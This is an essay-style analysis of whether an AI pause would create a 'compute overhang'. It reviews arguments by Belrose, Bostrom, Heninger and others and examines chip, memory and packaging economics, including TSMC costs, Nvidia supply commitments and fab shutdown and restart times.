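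Governments could spare most phones by closing the packaging and HBM lines instead of advanced fabs, since the same AI chip designers used almost all of that capacity. This would stop most accelerator production, but a cheating country could undo it more easily, because new packaging equipment arrives within a year, while a new advanced fab takes years to build. Governments would have to choose between sparing most ordinary electronics and imposing a ban that would take many years to reverse.

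One participant in Plan A's launch discussion would have governments stop production of EUV and older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, then gradually shut down the ones in use. GPUs would wear out and not be replaced, and governments could buy back those still working or reserve them for uses such as scientific simulation. The participant expects this to take years and to return new chips to roughly the level of 2005. This approach would affect every kind of computer, so it would be politically much harder than stopping AI alone. Retiring only the EUV machines would do less harm to other products, but it would not end AI chip production, since TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading accelerator of 2020, without EUV.

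## The overhang as a reason not to pause, and the reply that it would be small

Davidson fears a large stock of chips mainly because an agreement to restrain AI might collapse. Other writers think the chips would be dangerous even if a pause ended as planned, and some of them conclude that governments should not pause AI at all. Their argument has four premises:

- Chips keep improving, getting cheaper or growing in number during the pause.
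- The restriction ends suddenly.
- Developers can then use all the added computing power at once.
- Fast progress is more dangerous than steady progress, because people have less time to find and fix faults in one generation of models before the next arrives.

If all four are true, AI will be more dangerous just after a pause than it would have been at the same level of capability without one. The pause could still be worthwhile if the extra years did more good than the jump did harm. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who raise the overhang often leave unclear whether they think it makes a pause harmful or only less useful.

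### From OpenAI in 2023 to Bostrom in 2026

OpenAI used a version of the argument in its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people, arrived soon and then improved slowly. This was partly because an early arrival would probably mean "less of a compute overhang", as AGI would have fewer and weaker chips to run on. OpenAI was not discussing a pause in that passage, but its reasoning counts against one because a pause would delay AGI.

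Later that year, Scott Alexander applied the idea to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. In *Pause For Thought*, on Astral Codex Ten, he explained why the organizers of a debate on pausing could find nobody to defend that proposal. He argued that after six months the world would be back where it started but slightly worse off, for two reasons, one of which was the compute overhang.

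A fuller case came in September 2023 from an AI researcher, Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She expected any realistic pause to leave hardware alone. The open letter and the campaign group PauseAI both concentrated on software, and GPUs have so many other uses that a ban on chip research would be politically much harder. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought had doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate it grows in ten years by a factor of

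2^(10/2.5) = 16,

and in twenty years by a factor of 256. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use these gains to train stronger models. Belrose thought a gradual end would help but would not fully solve the problem, because the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would keep to a careful schedule.

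Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to sudden jumps in capability. When each generation is only a little stronger than the last, researchers can correct mistakes as they appear and use well-tested models to help align new ones.

Two parts of her argument are in some tension. She expects AI to improve gradually without a pause because capability follows a power law in training compute, with sharply diminishing returns. But those diminishing returns should also make any jump after a pause smaller. Suppose that a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used to train it and the exponent is chosen only for illustration. Sixteen times the computing power would then reduce the error by about 13 percent. This does not refute her argument, because a small fall in error can bring a noticeable gain in ability.

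In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) discusses the overhang only briefly. He models which launch date for superintelligence would be best for people alive today, and none of his models includes the supply of chips. He lists the overhang as one of 14 ways a pause could backfire. In that scenario, hardware and algorithms keep improving, and AI advances explosively once the pause ends, which is riskier than steady progress would have been. People would also have had no chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them. Bostrom does not estimate the probability or size of an overhang, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

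His rough practical advice is to move quickly to AGI and then be prepared to pause briefly before deploying it fully. In many of his models, the best choice is a pause of months or a few years at that stage, because researchers could study the system that matters. A pause that short would leave less time for new chips to accumulate. But he also considers an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs when dangerous AI systems are about to be developed, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centers are idle. Those idle centers would themselves be a reserve of computing power, held by companies already close to building such systems.

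### Whether a pause would slow hardware too

The LessWrong essay, written in August 2023 but posted later, rejects the assumption that hardware would keep improving at its usual rate during a pause. Progress in AI depends on chips, algorithms, and supporting infrastructure such as skilled teams and software for large training runs. A pause would reduce demand for all of these. Chip companies would spend less on research and new production capacity, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the work not done during the pause has to happen in sequence, so it might take almost as long afterward as it would have without a pause.

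The author also asks how fast developers would have to catch up for the pause to do harm. Suppose that, without a pause, D months would pass between the first models powerful enough to teach researchers much about aligning superintelligence and superintelligence itself. Suppose that after a pause the same stretch takes U months. The pause then costs researchers

D − U

months of work with the most informative models. If D is 24 and U is 6, they lose 18 months. The author expects D to be a couple of years at most and doubts that developers could use up a large overhang within months. If U came close to D, researchers would lose almost nothing and would still have gained the length of the pause. How much that gain is worth depends on what they can learn from weaker models in the meantime, and Belrose thinks they would learn little.

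One commenter on the essay replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Nvidia would release three generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, for a gain of 4³ = 64. The commenter multiplied by 64 again because algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware. Developers might also double their spending on the largest training runs every year, which would add another factor of eight.

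These rates are very high. Over three years, Belrose's doubling time gives a factor of only 2^(3/2.5), or about 2.3, for hardware, while the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that MIRI cites gives a factor of 27. Companies also probably wouldn't keep raising their budgets for something they were forbidden to do.

| Source of growth over three years | Commenter's factor | Slower assumptions |
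|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper chips | 64 | 2.3 |
| Better algorithms | 64 | 27 |
| Larger budgets | 8 | 1 |
| All three multiplied | about 32,000 | about 62 |

Most of the lower total is a software overhang, which would not depend directly on chip production. The factor of 2.3, however, covers only the price and quality of chips, not growth in their number. Much of the increase in either column would also have happened without a pause, but the commenter worries that after a pause it would arrive suddenly.

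Other readers doubted that demand for chips would fall much. One pointed out that Nvidia built its business selling graphics cards for video games, and that customers would want more chips to run existing models even if nobody could train larger ones. Another expected existing commitments to keep hardware research going for a few years, and thought that robotics would need many chips even with present-day AI. This reader also guessed that a pause would discourage newcomers to the field only if it lasted more than five years and people expected it to continue. A guest in a podcast interview summarized by Tom Reed believes that society could spend years finding uses for existing models if training stopped.

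The point about video games is weaker than it was, because AI accelerators now use nearly all advanced packaging and HBM, and the makers of those parts have few other large customers for them. The point about existing models is much stronger, since under a training pause chipmakers would lose only the orders meant for training and for services that depend on better models. One commenter therefore estimated, without giving a calculation, that pausing only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place.

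A pause on AI use would cut demand for chips far more. The essay's reply works well in that case for chips not yet made, but chips already installed would still be available when the pause ended. The reply is weakest if only some countries pause, as Belrose expects, because developers elsewhere would keep buying chips.

The essay cited the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and argued that they would be more cautious still if they lost their largest customers. A critic replied that factories take time to build and that Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, profits from keeping chips scarce. Chen reported that buyers again wanted more chips than factories could make in 2026. During such a shortage, a moderate drop in demand may reduce the backlog of orders without reducing output. Manufacturers' past responses to lost orders are better evidence than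 either interpretation of the 2023 shortage.

One of the critics preferred a pause on chip factories instead, arguing that if governments delayed a large factory by five years, its owners could not make up the lost time as software developers could. The overhang argument somewhat supports this proposal, because it counts much more against pausing AI while chip production continues than against pausing both.

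### Heninger's search for precedents

If overhangs are a common result of pauses, they should have appeared in other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023). He defines an overhang as the gap between what a technology can do given a pause and what it could do if the pause had never happened or had completely ended. The technology must depend on an important input, as fast cars depend on engines and AI on chips.

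Heninger searched for graphs in which a technology improves steadily, stops, and then improves very fast until it rejoins the old trend. He counted a case only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the stop and better inputs caused the catch-up. He used 135 entries in the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, most of which record a product's average cost and the quantity produced. He added 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress, which mostly record the best performance achieved to date. He looked at several hundred graphs in total, and he also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

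| Case | What Heninger examined | Cause of the interruption | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cars | Land speed record, 1900–2000 | Second World War | Two years of rapid gains from 1963, not quite back to the old trend |
| Optical cables | Bandwidth multiplied by distance | A new design that needed three changes at once | Rapid growth back to the old trend |
| Particle accelerators | Record collision energy | Diminishing returns from existing designs | Rapid growth with each new design |
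| Alcohol in the United States | Consumption before, during and after Prohibition | Legal ban, 1920–1933 | Lower consumption than before the ban |
| Nuclear power | Cost of building US reactors | Stricter safety rules | Higher costs; the rules remain |

Land speed records came closest to showing an overhang. Nobody set a new one between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very quickly for two years before stalling again. Heninger notes that few people put money into such cars. If more had been at stake, somebody might have built a jet car earlier and progress would have been smoother.

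Optical cables match the expected curve better, but a hard engineering problem caused the delay, so they are weak evidence about a pause imposed by governments. The same is true of particle accelerators. For alcohol, Heninger could not find production costs on both sides of Prohibition and used consumption instead, which depends on many things besides the efficiency of brewers and distillers.

For nuclear power, he compares forecasts instead of results. Supporters of nuclear power say that reasonable regulation could cut construction costs to about a tenth, back to the level of the 1960s. If they believed in a full overhang, they would extrapolate the falling costs of the 1960s to the present and predict reactors a million times cheaper. This is a fair point about what people expect, but governments never lifted the stricter rules, so nobody has seen how far costs would fall.

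Heninger first answers his title's question with an unqualified "No". A reader asked why the land speed record didn't count, and the evidence does seem to include one partial case. In his detailed conclusion, which is milder, Heninger considers a hardware overhang bad and plausible, but thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

He suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. First, governments seldom lift a restriction completely. Scientists temporarily halted work on recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, then replaced that halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. He also cites a study of policies that voters narrowly decided in state referendums, about 40 percent of which were still in force a century later. That is a high share after so long, but most of the policies had lapsed. Second, bans destroy enthusiasm.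 Investors may return soon after a ban, but skilled people who have moved to other fields take longer. Third, an important customer's pause can slow progress in the input itself, which is the LessWrong author's point about demand.

Several hundred graphs without a clear overhang are weaker evidence than they may sound, because few of those technologies ever went through the kind of pause in question. The relevant cases are technologies that were stopped from outside, had inputs that kept improving, and were then fully released. Heninger does not say how many there were, and from the cases he describes the number seems to be very small. One reader suggested looking at expired patents instead. When a patent on an important input expires and the input's price falls quickly, makers of the final product get a sudden improvement without any ban, and this must have happened many times.

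### Warships after the interwar treaties

Another reader gave the example of the naval treaties that began with the Washington conference of 1921–22. These limited the number and size of warships, and navies largely stopped building battleships until the system ended in 1936. Meanwhile, engineers kept improving aircraft and learning to operate them from ships. After the United States entered the Second World War, it built carriers rapidly. The reader counted each small escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one and calculated that American carrier strength rose about eightfold, from 7.3 at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945.

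Heninger found data on the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps for Italy's, but not for the other great powers. After speaking to Bean, who writes about naval history, he decided not to trust the figures. They mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places they appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. He found no dataset for the period accurate even to within a factor of two.

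Better data might not have settled the question. Heninger thinks that the size of a navy depends mainly on the international situation. Bean agreed that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and argued that with neither the treaties nor the war it would have had at most 30 full-sized carriers in 1945. Heninger therefore left his conclusion almost unchanged, but allowed that something like an overhang might have happened in the US navy.

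Even if it did, the case fits a production halt better than a training pause. The treaties limited the ships themselves. In 1941 the United States had better aircraft designs and idle industrial capacity but no hidden fleet, and it needed years to turn those designs and that capacity into carriers. A government that stopped chip production while designs improved might see similar growth after the halt ended, but not immediately.

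### How closely these cases resemble AI

In most of Heninger's cases, people had to redesign the technology before they could benefit from a better input. A jet engine could not set a record until somebody built a car around it, and the first jet-powered record came about five years after jet airliners arrived. AI developers can often get a stronger model by training a familiar design on more chips, which may already be in their data centers. A reader at AI Impacts similarly objected that many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which the reader expected to keep getting cheaper with or without a pause.

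Heninger's best reply is that record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a pause in building them could not have slowed engine development. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, so chip progress would slow if AI companies stopped buying.

That contrast is less sharp under a training pause. Airlines and air forces paid for better engines while nobody was breaking speed records, and companies that run chatbots and coding tools could likewise pay for better accelerators while nobody was training stronger models. The land speed record, Heninger's one partial example of an overhang, then becomes a closer precedent than he allows. Under a use pause, most of those customers would disappear too, and his doubts about continued progress in chips would be much better founded.

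## What chip, packaging and memory makers would do if AI orders stopped

Unless governments ordered a production halt, chip factory owners would decide how many more accelerators to make. They would compare what buyers were still willing to pay with the cost of running their factories and with what they could earn by making something else.

### The price at which a plant stops

A plant has fixed costs, such as machines the company has already bought, and variable costs, such as silicon and chemicals, which it avoids by stopping. Suppose it makes Q wafers at a price of P each, with variable costs of V per wafer and fixed costs of F. If it runs, its profit is

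(P − V) × Q − F.

An idle plant still loses its fixed costs. In the short run, the owner therefore does better to run it whenever the price of its output exceeds the variable cost of production, even at a loss. Fixed costs matter again later, when the machines need replacing.

TSMC's accounts allow a rough estimate of V. For 2025, TSMC reported revenue of NT$3,809 billion and production costs of NT$1,528 billion. Those costs included NT$638 billion (42 percent) of depreciation, the yearly charge for the aging of plants and machines, and NT$236 billion of pay and benefits for production staff. The table applies these proportions to a wafer with an illustrative price of $20,000.

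| Cost of one wafer | Amount | Does TSMC avoid it by stopping? |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $3,350 | No |
| Production staff | $1,240 | Only by dismissing them |
| Materials, power, maintenance and the rest | $3,440 | Mostly |

If the price fell to $6,000, TSMC would lose about $2,030 on each wafer. If it stopped the line but kept the staff, it would lose $4,590 for each wafer it did not make, so it would keep the line running. Stopping would save money only if the price fell below $3,440, a drop of 83 percent. If TSMC also dismissed the staff, the threshold would be $4,680, a drop of 77 percent.

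These are averages for the whole company, including old plants that have largely finished depreciating, so depreciation is probably a larger share of costs on the newest lines. An idle plant would also still need some power and maintenance, because clean rooms need filtered air whether or not they contain wafers. Both points suggest the price would have to fall even further before TSMC stopped an advanced line. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has also risen, from about 60 percent for 2025 to the 67.7 percent managers reported on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

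However, TSMC makes Nvidia's dies to order and cannot discount them for another buyer, so it can sell them only if Nvidia still wants them. Nvidia has a large margin too, with cost of revenue at 25.1 percent of sales in the quarter to April 26, 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). At that ratio, an accelerator that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to supply, and Nvidia could cut the price by nearly three-quarters before it lost money on each one.

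Under a training pause, much smaller price cuts would probably attract companies that run existing models. Under a use pause, no price cut would attract anyone except buyers who wanted to store chips for the restart.

Nvidia might also order fewer chips long before prices fell that far, because a dominant seller often earns more by selling less at a higher price. The calculation for TSMC therefore gives only the lowest price at which production could continue.

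### The memory slump of 2022–23

Memory makers sell a fairly standard product to many customers, so their last slump is a better test of the rule. Demand for computers and phones fell after the pandemic, and memory prices collapsed during 2022. That October, SK hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. In November, Micron said it would start about 20 percent fewer wafers than it had in the summer, and by June 2023 it had deepened the cut to nearly 30 percent. Samsung waited until April 2023 to announce production cuts, on the same day it reported that its quarterly operating profit had fallen by about 96 percent.

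The companies were losing money on memory by early 2023, but they kept most of their lines running, as the rule predicts. They cut investment first, then cut production months after prices began to fall. If they did the same in an AI pause, they would keep adding to the stock of memory for two or three quarters.

The slump was much milder than a use pause would be. People still bought phones and laptops, only fewer of them, and no memory maker had to decide what to do with a product its customers were forbidden to use.

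### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Contracts could delay the response further. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers for components and manufacturing capacity grew almost eightfold in a year. They were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of a company filing, and $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. They reached $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and $390 billion on October 25, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear contracts for memory.

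| Nvidia's fiscal year | Payments due under the $390 billion |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to late January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

The figure for fiscal 2028 is close to the full cost of the products Nvidia plans to sell that year. The company is on course for revenue of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 and expects about 75 percent more the year after, or roughly $740 billion. It forecasts a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent, which implies costs of about $200 billion to $208 billion. The comparison is approximate because Nvidia buys some parts in one year and sells them in the next. Still, if a pause had begun at the end of October 2026, Nvidia would already have contracted for more than a year of rapidly growing output.

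Nvidia might not have to pay for everything in its purchase agreements. It says it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of them before it places firm orders, possibly at extra cost, but it does not say how much of the total is flexible.

Even if a contract binds Nvidia to pay, the factory might not keep producing. If Nvidia expected to sell the chips eventually, it would probably take them, since it would owe the money anyway. If it saw no prospect of selling them, it could pay the supplier to stop, and both could be better off if the supplier had another use for the production line. Memory makers might be the least willing to renegotiate, because they signed many of their contracts during a shortage and would want Nvidia to keep paying shortage prices in a slump. A production halt, by contrast, would make it illegal to fulfill the contracts and would probably release both sides from many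 of them.

Customers also pay some manufacturers in advance. At the end of 2025, TSMC held NT$190 billion (about $6 billion) that customers had paid to reserve capacity, down from NT$291 billion a year earlier. That equals about 18 days of TSMC's revenue, so it would not keep its production lines busy for long. A summary of *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025* lists $3.5 billion of prepaid supply and capacity agreements. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, has since said that the company may prepay suppliers more to help them expand.

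Nvidia's ability to pay would also weaken in a use pause. In the quarter to April 2026, three direct customers provided 54 percent of its revenue. It has guaranteed rent that OpenAI will owe on a data-center complex in Ohio. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia's exposure there could reach $105 billion, but that each guarantee begins only when a building is ready for use, starting in fiscal 2029. After that, a pause that stopped OpenAI from earning money could leave Nvidia paying OpenAI's rent as well as its own suppliers.

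### When governments closed off one market

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20, an accelerator it sold to Chinese customers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase obligations that it no longer expected to use. In the same quarter it had sold $4.6 billion of Hopper data-center chips, the generation that includes the H20, in China. Since the charge values goods at cost rather than at sale price, Nvidia's unsold H20s and its orders for more probably amounted to at least a quarter's sales.

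This is evidence that purchase commitments can turn into a financial loss without adding usable chips to the installed stock. Nvidia could easily absorb the loss, which was about a tenth of the quarter's revenue, but the $390 billion it had committed by October 2026 was more than 80 times as large.

Nvidia's H20 sales in China did not recover after the US government began granting export licenses in August 2025. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter to October, according to an automated summary by VectorShift, which attributes the low sales to geopolitics and Chinese competition. Sales to buyers elsewhere more than made up for the loss, and Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

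The H200, a much faster chip, is a clearer case of manufacturers moving capacity. President Trump approved exports to China in December 2025. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) estimated that Chinese customers might want $40 billion to $50 billion worth if supply were unlimited, but noted that they would compete with existing customers for scarce capacity. Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) reports that Beijing then restricted purchases to help Chinese chipmakers. By late April 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing under its H200 licenses.

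On March 5, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to its next generation, Vera Rubin. The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin* says the newspaper relied on two people with knowledge of the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia and TSMC did not immediately comment. Rubin's dies use a newer TSMC process than the H200's, so the capacity that moved was probably packaging, or lines that TSMC could re-equip. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended in October.

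In both cases, buyers in other countries wanted more AI chips than Nvidia could supply. If only China or only the United States paused, much of the capacity would likewise go on making accelerators for everyone else. If all the major countries paused use, manufacturers would have to find work outside AI.

### Logic fabs, memory plants and packaging lines

Fabs for advanced logic chips would find it easiest to switch to other products, because the lines that make AI dies can also make processors for phones and computers. If a phone chip is already in production on the same process, TSMC has the masks (the plates that carry each layer's pattern) and could soon start more wafers. The first extra chips would probably be ready in three or four months, based on Epoch AI's timings for accelerators. Moving a product from an older process would require a redesign and new masks, which would usually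 take a year or more.

Demand for the extra chips is harder to estimate. Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimate in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) that Nvidia used about 20 percent of TSMC's capacity in 2025. TSMC earned 58 percent of its revenue that year from high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, and 29 percent from smartphones. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, phone makers would have to buy about 69 percent more chips to use the capacity Nvidia left. Their orders grew by 11 percent in 2025.

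Sales of chips for cars, household devices and other products could fill part of the gap. TSMC's revenue from everything outside high-performance computing grew by NT$199 billion, or 14 percent, in 2025. That increase equaled about 5 percent of the company's total revenue, so another year like it would fill roughly a quarter of the gap.

Epoch AI's figures suggest an easier adjustment. If AI chips took only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies in 2025, other products would need to grow by about 14 percent to replace them. Another year of growth like 2025's would nearly be enough. Dean and Patel's figure may be higher partly because they infer capacity from revenue, which includes what AI companies pay TSMC for packaging as well as wafers.

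Both estimates will understate the problem if the pause comes later. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) cites TSMC's forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators will grow by more than 50 percent a year over five years. Demand for phone and car chips is unlikely to grow that fast. TSMC could attract more orders by cutting prices, especially from customers on its 7-nanometer process, which provided 14 percent of wafer revenue in 2025. Those customers would first have to redesign their chips.

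HBM stacks consist of DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that phones and computers use, so SK hynix, Samsung and Micron could make ordinary DRAM on many of the same wafer lines. The switch would probably take several months, as they changed products and the new wafers passed through the plant. The machines that connect and stack HBM chips would be used much less.

Other buyers seem likely to take the memory that AI companies would no longer order. In June 2026 eWeek reported that Micron had sold all its HBM output through the end of the year and that AI was also making ordinary memory scarce for device makers. Nvidia blamed high memory and system prices for slower demand for consumer PCs. finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026) reports that by September Micron had contracts for more than 75 percent of the following year's output.

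But AI caused much of this shortage, so a use pause would also end much of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 memory wafers become HBM, 20 become ordinary memory for AI servers, and 60 go into phones, laptops and everything else. If AI orders stopped, memory makers would have 100 wafers for customers who had been buying 60. Even if lower prices persuaded those customers to buy 25 percent more, they would take only 75, and the manufacturers would have to idle a quarter of their lines, a cut about as deep as Micron's in 2023.

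Advanced packaging has the fewest customers outside AI. AI chips use more than 90 percent of CoWoS capacity, so other customers, such as network switch makers, would need to order at least ten times as much to fill the lines. Converting the lines quickly would help TSMC little, because so few other products need them. TSMC could store dies and memory stacks for later, but it would have little reason to assemble them into accelerators that nobody wanted.

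Some outside suppliers would be less exposed. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with SPIL for packaging and with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Kinsus for substrates, the bases on which packaged chips sit. Ordinary processors also need packaging and substrates, so these companies could probably return some capacity to earlier customers.

An idle packaging line would also cost TSMC less than an idle fab. Packaging was only part of the roughly 14 percent of 2025 revenue that the company earned from everything except wafers. In a worldwide use pause, TSMC might therefore stop most of its CoWoS lines while keeping many of its fabs busy with phone and computer chips. Accelerator production would then collapse while most of the industry kept running.

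### The training pauses of 2026

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are a small test case. In August OpenAI said it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. Both companies continued to sell access to existing models.

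Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter from late July to October 25, up 21 percent from the previous quarter, but customers had ordered many of those chips before the pauses. Nvidia's plans for later years are a better guide to demand. During the same quarter it added $111 billion to its supply commitments, and in November it raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from about 70 percent to 75 percent. Kress said that demand still exceeded supply.

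One or both companies could have cut orders without it showing in these totals, since Nvidia does not list their orders separately. A large, lasting cut would be hard to miss. Dean and Patel estimate that the two companies accounted for about $100 billion of the $400 billion that the United States spent on AI infrastructure in 2025, mostly through Amazon and Microsoft. A delay of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed, though, and neither company had much reason to cancel chips that would arrive months later.

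The evidence shows only that short, voluntary training pauses at two companies did not visibly reduce chip production. A compulsory pause of a year or more would affect every developer and might persuade cloud companies to revise their plans.

### Building for stock

If manufacturers expected a use pause to be short, they might keep making accelerators and store them. Suppose a chip costs Nvidia $25 to supply and sells for $100 today. Dean and Patel expect new designs to make AI chips worthless after about three years. If the chip loses value at a steady rate, it will be worth

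100 × (1 − T/3)

dollars after a pause of T years. This is more than $25 as long as T is less than 2.25. A company certain that the pause would end within two years could therefore make money by building for stock. If it saw only a 50 percent chance that anyone would ever be allowed to use the chips, the limit would fall to 1.5 years.

This leaves out interest, storage and the low prices that might follow if every company sold its stock at once. It may also overstate how fast chips lose value. According to VectorShift's summary, cloud companies were still fully using Nvidia's Ampere chips in late 2025, about five years after that generation appeared. If a pause also slowed the design of new chips, old ones would stay valuable even longer.

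Nvidia could afford to continue production without sales for a while. At its October 2026 rate of sales, it spends about $29 billion a quarter on the products it sells, and its net income for that quarter was $65 billion. That profit could pay for about six months of production. Nvidia could also pay TSMC to keep the lines available without running them. Dean and Patel's figures imply that the fab capacity Nvidia used in 2025 depreciated by only about $6 billion that year.

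If the pause were open-ended, Nvidia would cancel whatever orders it could, and TSMC and the memory makers would look for other customers even at low prices. Companies that had lived through an earlier collapse might act sooner. Dean and Patel describe how makers of gas turbines expanded for an expected boom in electricity demand in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when it did not come, which left such suppliers wary of relying on AI demand.

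The H200 seems to have gone through both stages. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held a large stock of them, probably for sale in China. About two months later, with Chinese sales still blocked, it had reportedly moved the H200's production capacity to Rubin. The switch was unusually easy because Nvidia had a better AI chip ready and customers waiting for it. In a worldwide use pause, Nvidia could not redirect capacity to another AI chip in this way. It might keep its production plans for longer if it expected the ban to end, or cut them much more sharply if it did not.

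## What it costs to halt the supply chain, and how long it takes to restart

Under a production halt, manufacturers could no longer make AI chips to stockpile, and they would have to decide what condition to leave their production lines in. A company that keeps an idle line powered and staffed may need only days or weeks to restart it, while one that abandons the line may have to rebuild much of the plant.

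### What happens when a fab stops

Fabs run day and night because their owners could not otherwise recover the cost of the machines. Stopping suddenly is also wasteful, because interrupting the printing of circuits usually damages some of the wafers in progress (Fortune, 2021).

A planned stop is slower and safer than a sudden one. The chipmaker NXP normally takes about a week to idle one of its two fabs in Austin, Texas, for scheduled maintenance, and two more weeks to restart it. It had no time for that in February 2021, when a winter storm cut off the plants' power, water and most of their gas. About 20 people stayed at each site around the clock to keep it safe.

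Utilities returned in late February. Staff spent several days checking the air and the safety systems before they could test the machines. Each fab has just under 1,000 machines, and staff had to power up each one, measure stray particles a thousandth as wide as a human hair, and certify it for production. Powering up took many days, and certification took several more. In mid-March, NXP had resumed some production but was still checking the plants' safety.

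The cold did further damage. NXP's clean rooms normally stay within one degree of their target temperature. Without heating, copper pipes burst and ruined air-handling units that NXP had expected to last as long as the building. Workers cut the units out and lifted them by crane through holes in the roof.

These details suggest three ways to leave a line idle for a year or two. A warm line keeps its power, filtered air and staff, who can test the machines regularly, so it could probably restart within weeks. In a careful shutdown, the owner finishes or stores the wafers, makes the chemicals safe and keeps only enough power and staff to prevent damage. Restarting would take at least as long as NXP's two-week restart, because parts could deteriorate over a much longer stop. An abandoned line loses its climate control and workers, and the owner may sell the machines. Restarting it could take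 nearly as long as equipping a new plant.

A ban on only new wafer starts would let factories finish the wafers in progress and shut down in an orderly way. If governments banned all further work at once, factories would have to store or scrap unfinished wafers.

### Stoppages of days and weeks

Samsung's Austin plant stopped in the same storm as NXP's. ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* quotes Samsung executive Han Seung-hoon as saying the company knew about the cuts beforehand and had time to prepare. The stoppage still affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 billion to 400 billion won, or $270 million to $360 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. That is roughly $3,800 to $5,100 per wafer, though the count may include wafers that Samsung started late as well as those it lost. Reuters (2021) reported that NXP expected to lose about $100 million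 of revenue.

Damage from a March 2021 fire at Renesas's Naka factory in Japan took longer to repair because the fire destroyed machines. As many as 1,600 people a day came from equipment makers, suppliers, builders and other companies to help, according to Renesas (2021). The last replacement machine arrived on May 27. Evertiq reports that Renesas had aimed for full capacity by the end of May, but Renesas's *UPDATE 10* (2021) gives June 24 as the date of full recovery. Customers waited even longer for some products, because new wafers take weeks or months to pass through the plant.

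In early 2022 a contaminated material closed two Japanese flash-memory plants, run jointly by Kioxia and Western Digital, for two weeks (Armstrong, 2022). Western Digital (2022) announced normal operations in late February but expected to lose about 7 exabytes (7 billion gigabytes) of memory, mostly over two quarters as output recovered. That is about 29 percent of the company's output in one quarter, according to Blocks & Files' *Chemical contamination at Kioxia, Western Digital NAND fabs cleaned up* (2022). The expected loss was therefore nearly four weeks of production, about twice the length of the closure.

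TSMC recovered much faster from an earthquake in April 2024. Its fabs kept their power, its EUV machines were not damaged, and more than 70 percent of its equipment was working again within ten hours, as Chen and Lin reported for DIGITIMES Asia. The company estimated its loss at NT$3 billion after insurance. Another earthquake in January 2025 cost NT$5.3 billion, or about half a day's revenue, partly because TSMC had to scrap wafers (TSMC, 2025). The company did not change its forecast for the year.

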